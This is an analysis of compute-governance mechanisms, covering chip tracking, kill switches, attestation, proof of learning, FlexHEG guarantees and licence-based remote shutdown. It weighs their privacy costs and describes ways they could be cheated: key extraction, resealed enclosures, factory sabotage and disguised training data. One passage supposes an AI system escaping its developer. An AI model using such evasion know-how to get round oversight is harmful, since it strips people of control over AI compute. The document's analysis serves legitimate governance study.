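Beijing's suspicion of American tracking tools is part of a wider worry about compute governance. The insurance argument's sixth premise is that the infrastructure creates no danger comparable to those it guards against. But the infrastructure could concentrate authority, as discussed earlier, and it could also enable surveillance. The worry about surveillance is what officials, companies and foreign governments could learn from the infrastructure and how they could use that information.

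### What each instrument exposes

| Instrument | What it exposes | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners, declared sites and resales | The registry's keeper, or everyone if it is public |
| Physical inspection | Floor plans, serial numbers and whatever inspectors see on site | The inspecting authority |
| Location check | A chip's identity and its greatest possible distance from a server | Whoever runs the servers |
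| Reporting threshold | The developer's name, the size of the run and sometimes its safety measures | A government agency |
| Cloud customer check | The customer's identity, owners, stated purpose and chip-hours | The cloud company, and the government in high-risk cases |
| Workload classification | Whether a customer is probably training a model or running one | The cloud company |

None of these instruments requires a developer to hand over its model or training data, and companies already hold much of the information that the instruments would collect. Customers' bills record chip-hours, and *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the chip-tracking bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, points out that operators also track each chip's temperature and power use. The main change would be that others could see this information and combine it with other data. From a registry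 entry, a chip-hour total and a date, a rival could work out that a company has started a training run four times as large as its last one.

Developers therefore have good reason to worry about commercial secrets, especially when the cloud company that checks them also builds competing models. Ordinary people have more to fear from political misuse, and that risk depends mostly on the threshold. A high threshold would cover only the few dozen organisations that train frontier models, and no private citizens. But if everyone who rented a chip had to explain why, a government could find out which journalists and opposition groups were using AI and for what.

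Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that attackers could exploit tracking features and that the resulting records might reveal sensitive sites. This is a serious objection to precise tracking of military or intelligence computers. It is weaker for timing checks on commercial data centres, because these checks can place a chip only within tens of miles and the largest of these sites are visible from space anyway. The Chip Security Act would also let secure sites with no internet connection use audits instead.

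### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

Foreign customers fear that chips could contain something worse than tracking, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system, or a kill switch, which lets someone disable a device from a distance. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

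Nvidia published its reply in English and Chinese (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). The company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote it; he is a former US government cybersecurity official (MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025)). In the reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he denied that Nvidia's chips had any such features and called the features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors also run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, so a stolen kill switch could do harm far beyond AI companies.

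Reber compared these proposals to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged trust in the systems it was supposed to protect.

The comparison fits a control that can read data or disable a chip, but not a location check, which needs only a signed reply. Reber himself distinguished hardware kill switches from optional software that the user controls. Nvidia's location software will no longer be optional for some foreign cloud companies, but it is still very different from a kill switch.

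The clause of the Chip Security Act that CAIS Action Fund quotes provides only that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Supporters say that the Act forbids kill switches, but under this clause a company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one. The bill would have officials assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including ones that check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Foreign buyers could reasonably see location tracking as a first step toward such controls.

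### Designs that reveal less

A location check can reveal less if the chip does the timing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the chip contacts a server without identifying itself, calculates how far away it could be, and signs a statement that it is in a permitted area. All such checks depend on the chip's secret key, which someone with physical access might extract. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead, a method that re-identified up to 100% of them in small tests.

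A cloud company could also reveal less by reporting only that a customer had crossed the chip-hour threshold, not the exact total. This would cost almost nothing, but the authority would have to trust the company's count.

Some claims concern the software itself, for instance that a developer ran a required safety test. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what is running there:

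1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original.
4. The chip signs the hash, and the outsider compares it with the hash of the approved software.

A regulator could write a test that reveals only a model's score, so that the developer would not see the questions and the regulator would not see the model. Petrie and colleagues report that researchers have built a prototype of such a test. Nvidia's H100 chip has the necessary features, but in April 2025 they did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. Ordinary processors have similar features but are much slower. In tests that Gomes cites, AI chips ran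 models about 12 times as fast on average.

These environments are also not fully secure. Ansari lists several successful attacks on Intel's version, and the H100's protections were not designed to withstand an owner who physically attacks the chip.

Another approach is to check training after it has happened. In "proof of learning", which Ansari credits to Jia and colleagues, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector repeats some of the intervals and checks that the results match the saved copies. If a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has faked 2% of them, repeating 150 at random gives a 95% chance of including a fake one and takes 1.5% of the original compute.

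The inspector needs the model and data for those intervals, so this method exposes some secrets. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed repeating the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof would be more private because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. However, Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for training on this scale.

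The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts each AI chip in a protective enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor" that monitors what enters and leaves the chip. The guarantee processor issues signed receipts for the chip's work. Other guarantee processors can combine these receipts into a general statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of compute. The design would be public so that rival countries could look for backdoors.

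This protection uses computing power. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that encrypting the data an H100 sends to the wider network would take about 0.5% of its computing power, encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to and from memory about 11%. Their rough guess is that a 1–2% increase in total cost would be acceptable in normal use, which is $4.3–8.6 billion a year at Nvidia's recent rate of data-centre sales.

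| Design | What it proves | What stays hidden | Cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location check | The chip is outside restricted countries | Exact location and workload | Low | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Chip-hour total | The most compute a customer could have used at one company | Code, data and model | Very low | Already used for billing |
| Trusted execution with attestation | Approved software ran on a genuine chip | Model, data and test questions | Little new hardware, but some loss of speed | On sale for cloud security, but not ready for frontier runs in April 2025 |
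| Proof of learning | The declared training produced the model | Intervals that nobody repeats | Storage and some repeated training | Research |
| FlexHEG | Claims about compute, data or location across many chips | Almost everything else | 1–2% of hardware cost as a target | Partial prototype that measures power use |

### Proving that a run stayed below a limit

Suppose two countries agree to limit training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer trains a model on 16,000 chips for 90 days and, at the chip speed assumed earlier, uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It wants to show that it obeyed the limit without revealing its model, its data or the exact total. With the FlexHEG design, it could do so as follows:

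1. The developer switches every chip off and on to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor sets its counter to zero.
2. During training, each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations.
3. When a chip sends results to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed to them and each chip's count.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.
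5. At the end, a guarantee processor adds up the counts and signs a certificate that the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The other country checks the signature.

The logs list chips separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. At 28 bytes per chip, a log for 16,000 chips takes up less than half a megabyte.

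A developer could try to cheat by training one model up to the limit and feeding it, disguised as data, into a second run. An auditor could prevent this by checking samples of the data, but would then see some of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processors could instead refuse outside data until it was three months old. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would then take ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

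The certificate covers only this model. To show that it had trained nothing larger, the developer would have to account for all its other chips, including idle ones. The other country would also need a registry and inspections to know that no secret chips existed. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions would need both, so the system could keep models and data private but not the chips' owners or locations.

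Since a government can send auditors into its own country's companies, FlexHEG is most useful between rivals who can't agree on an auditor.

### Why tamper-evident may be enough

Nobody knows how to build a tamper-proof enclosure, one that would keep out every attacker. Petrie and Aarne think national governments could probably break into the best enclosures available. A tamper-evident enclosure is meant only to ensure that anyone who opens it leaves a trace.

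Nuclear safeguards work similarly. The International Atomic Energy Agency seals containers in a country's declared stores of nuclear material, leaves cameras running and sends inspectors to check them. These measures can't physically stop the country from taking the material, but it knows that a broken seal would raise the alarm, ideally before it could build a weapon.

AI chips suit this approach because a large training run needs so many of them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. Suppose inspectors examine 1% of enclosures at random and detect only one in ten of the skilfully resealed ones they examine. A country that tampers with one chip then has a 0.1% chance of being caught. If it tampers with 1,000, the chance rises to 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

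This calculation assumes that each forgery has an independent chance of failing. It would be wrong if a single method fooled inspectors every time, and some Cold War seals were apparently vulnerable. A country could also sabotage the guarantee processors at the factory. To make this harder, inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the public design, or each enclosure could hold processors from three manufacturers and act on the majority result.

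Evidence of tampering is enough if other countries can respond before the run finishes, but it doesn't help if a government seizes a data centre and doesn't care who finds out. To guarantee that a rule will still restrict the chips in future, the enclosure would have to destroy the chip, for example with a voltage surge, when someone broke in. Such an enclosure is harder to build and could destroy expensive chips by mistake.

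### Reporting and stopping

Designs that only report are the hardest to abuse. Petrie and colleagues argue that such designs would give states no new coercive power, since a determined government can already carry out extensive surveillance. Their argument is a little too reassuring, because governments are more likely to use surveillance when it is cheap. But an official with only a report would still need police, courts or a cloud company to stop anyone, and each of them might refuse.

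The same limitation makes these designs least useful in the worlds where alignment is hardest. If a country ignores an agreement, a certificate of what its chips have done won't slow it down.

Most designs for stopping chips remotely, including the Compute Pause Button, use licences that an authority must renew. An owner could block a "stop" message but can't forge a new licence without the authority's key. One design would cut a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence ran out. Gomes proposes a milder rule, under which missing a regular compliance check would restrict a chip without shutting it down immediately.

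The shorter the licence, the more power the authority has. If licences last 90 days and expire on evenly spread dates, only a third of the chips would stop within 30 days of a decision to halt renewals. That would be too slow to contain an AI system that had escaped its developer. With weekly licences, every chip would stop within a week, but each data centre would need the authority's approval 52 times a year. A hostile government could exploit that dependence, and so could a hacker who stole the key.

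Governments have simpler ways than kill switches to stop chips within their own borders. They can order cloud companies to close accounts, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all chips are in monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. Four of the eight treaty proposals they compare still include kill switches. A switch inside the chip adds the most when the chip is abroad, hidden or controlled by a government that refuses to cooperate, which is also when foreign buyers would fear it most.

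For a domestic slowdown, it therefore makes sense to stop chips through law and the electricity supply, and to design the hardware only to report.

### Dormant controls and who holds the keys

One compromise is to build enforcement features into chips but leave them switched off until a crisis. This would avoid waiting years for new hardware. But buyers have to worry about who could switch the features on, and a promise to leave them off until then is hard to verify.

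The safest version would let owners decide whether to install updates, so nobody could turn a reporting chip into a restricted one without the owner's consent. A government could still order companies in its territory to install the update. If the chips accepted forced updates, the dormant feature would be almost as dangerous as an active one.

Designers could limit the danger by permanently guaranteeing some uses, such as running small clusters or approved models. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. But nobody could reliably force owners to fix a mistake in these guarantees, and the people in charge might never agree to limit their own power.

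Several governments could also share control, so that no licence was valid without enough signatures. Suppose five governments, including the United States and China, each hold a key:

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Who can stop the chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | All five governments together | Each country can keep its own chips running |
| Any three | Any three governments | Three allies can shut down a rival |
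| All five | Any one government | One government can shut down everyone |

Requiring more governments to sign makes chips easier to stop, because a licence expires unless enough governments renew it. But it also protects users from new restrictions sent as updates, which take effect only once enough governments sign them.

The switch could not restrain China if Beijing could renew its own licences, but without that power China would have a strong reason to use only its own chips. The three-signature rule might satisfy both countries, but only if neither could count on two allies among the other key holders. The rule is also untested. Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs and no agreement on what should happen when a government doesn't respond.

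Alternatively, each country could bind its own chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a "binding commitment", in which an owner locks a chip to a rule for a fixed period and can't undo the lock, and others can verify it. Two rivals could take turns, each locking a few more chips after the other had done so, and renew the locks before they expired. No government would hold a key to another country's chips. A country could still refuse to renew, but its rival would see this while the existing locks were in force.
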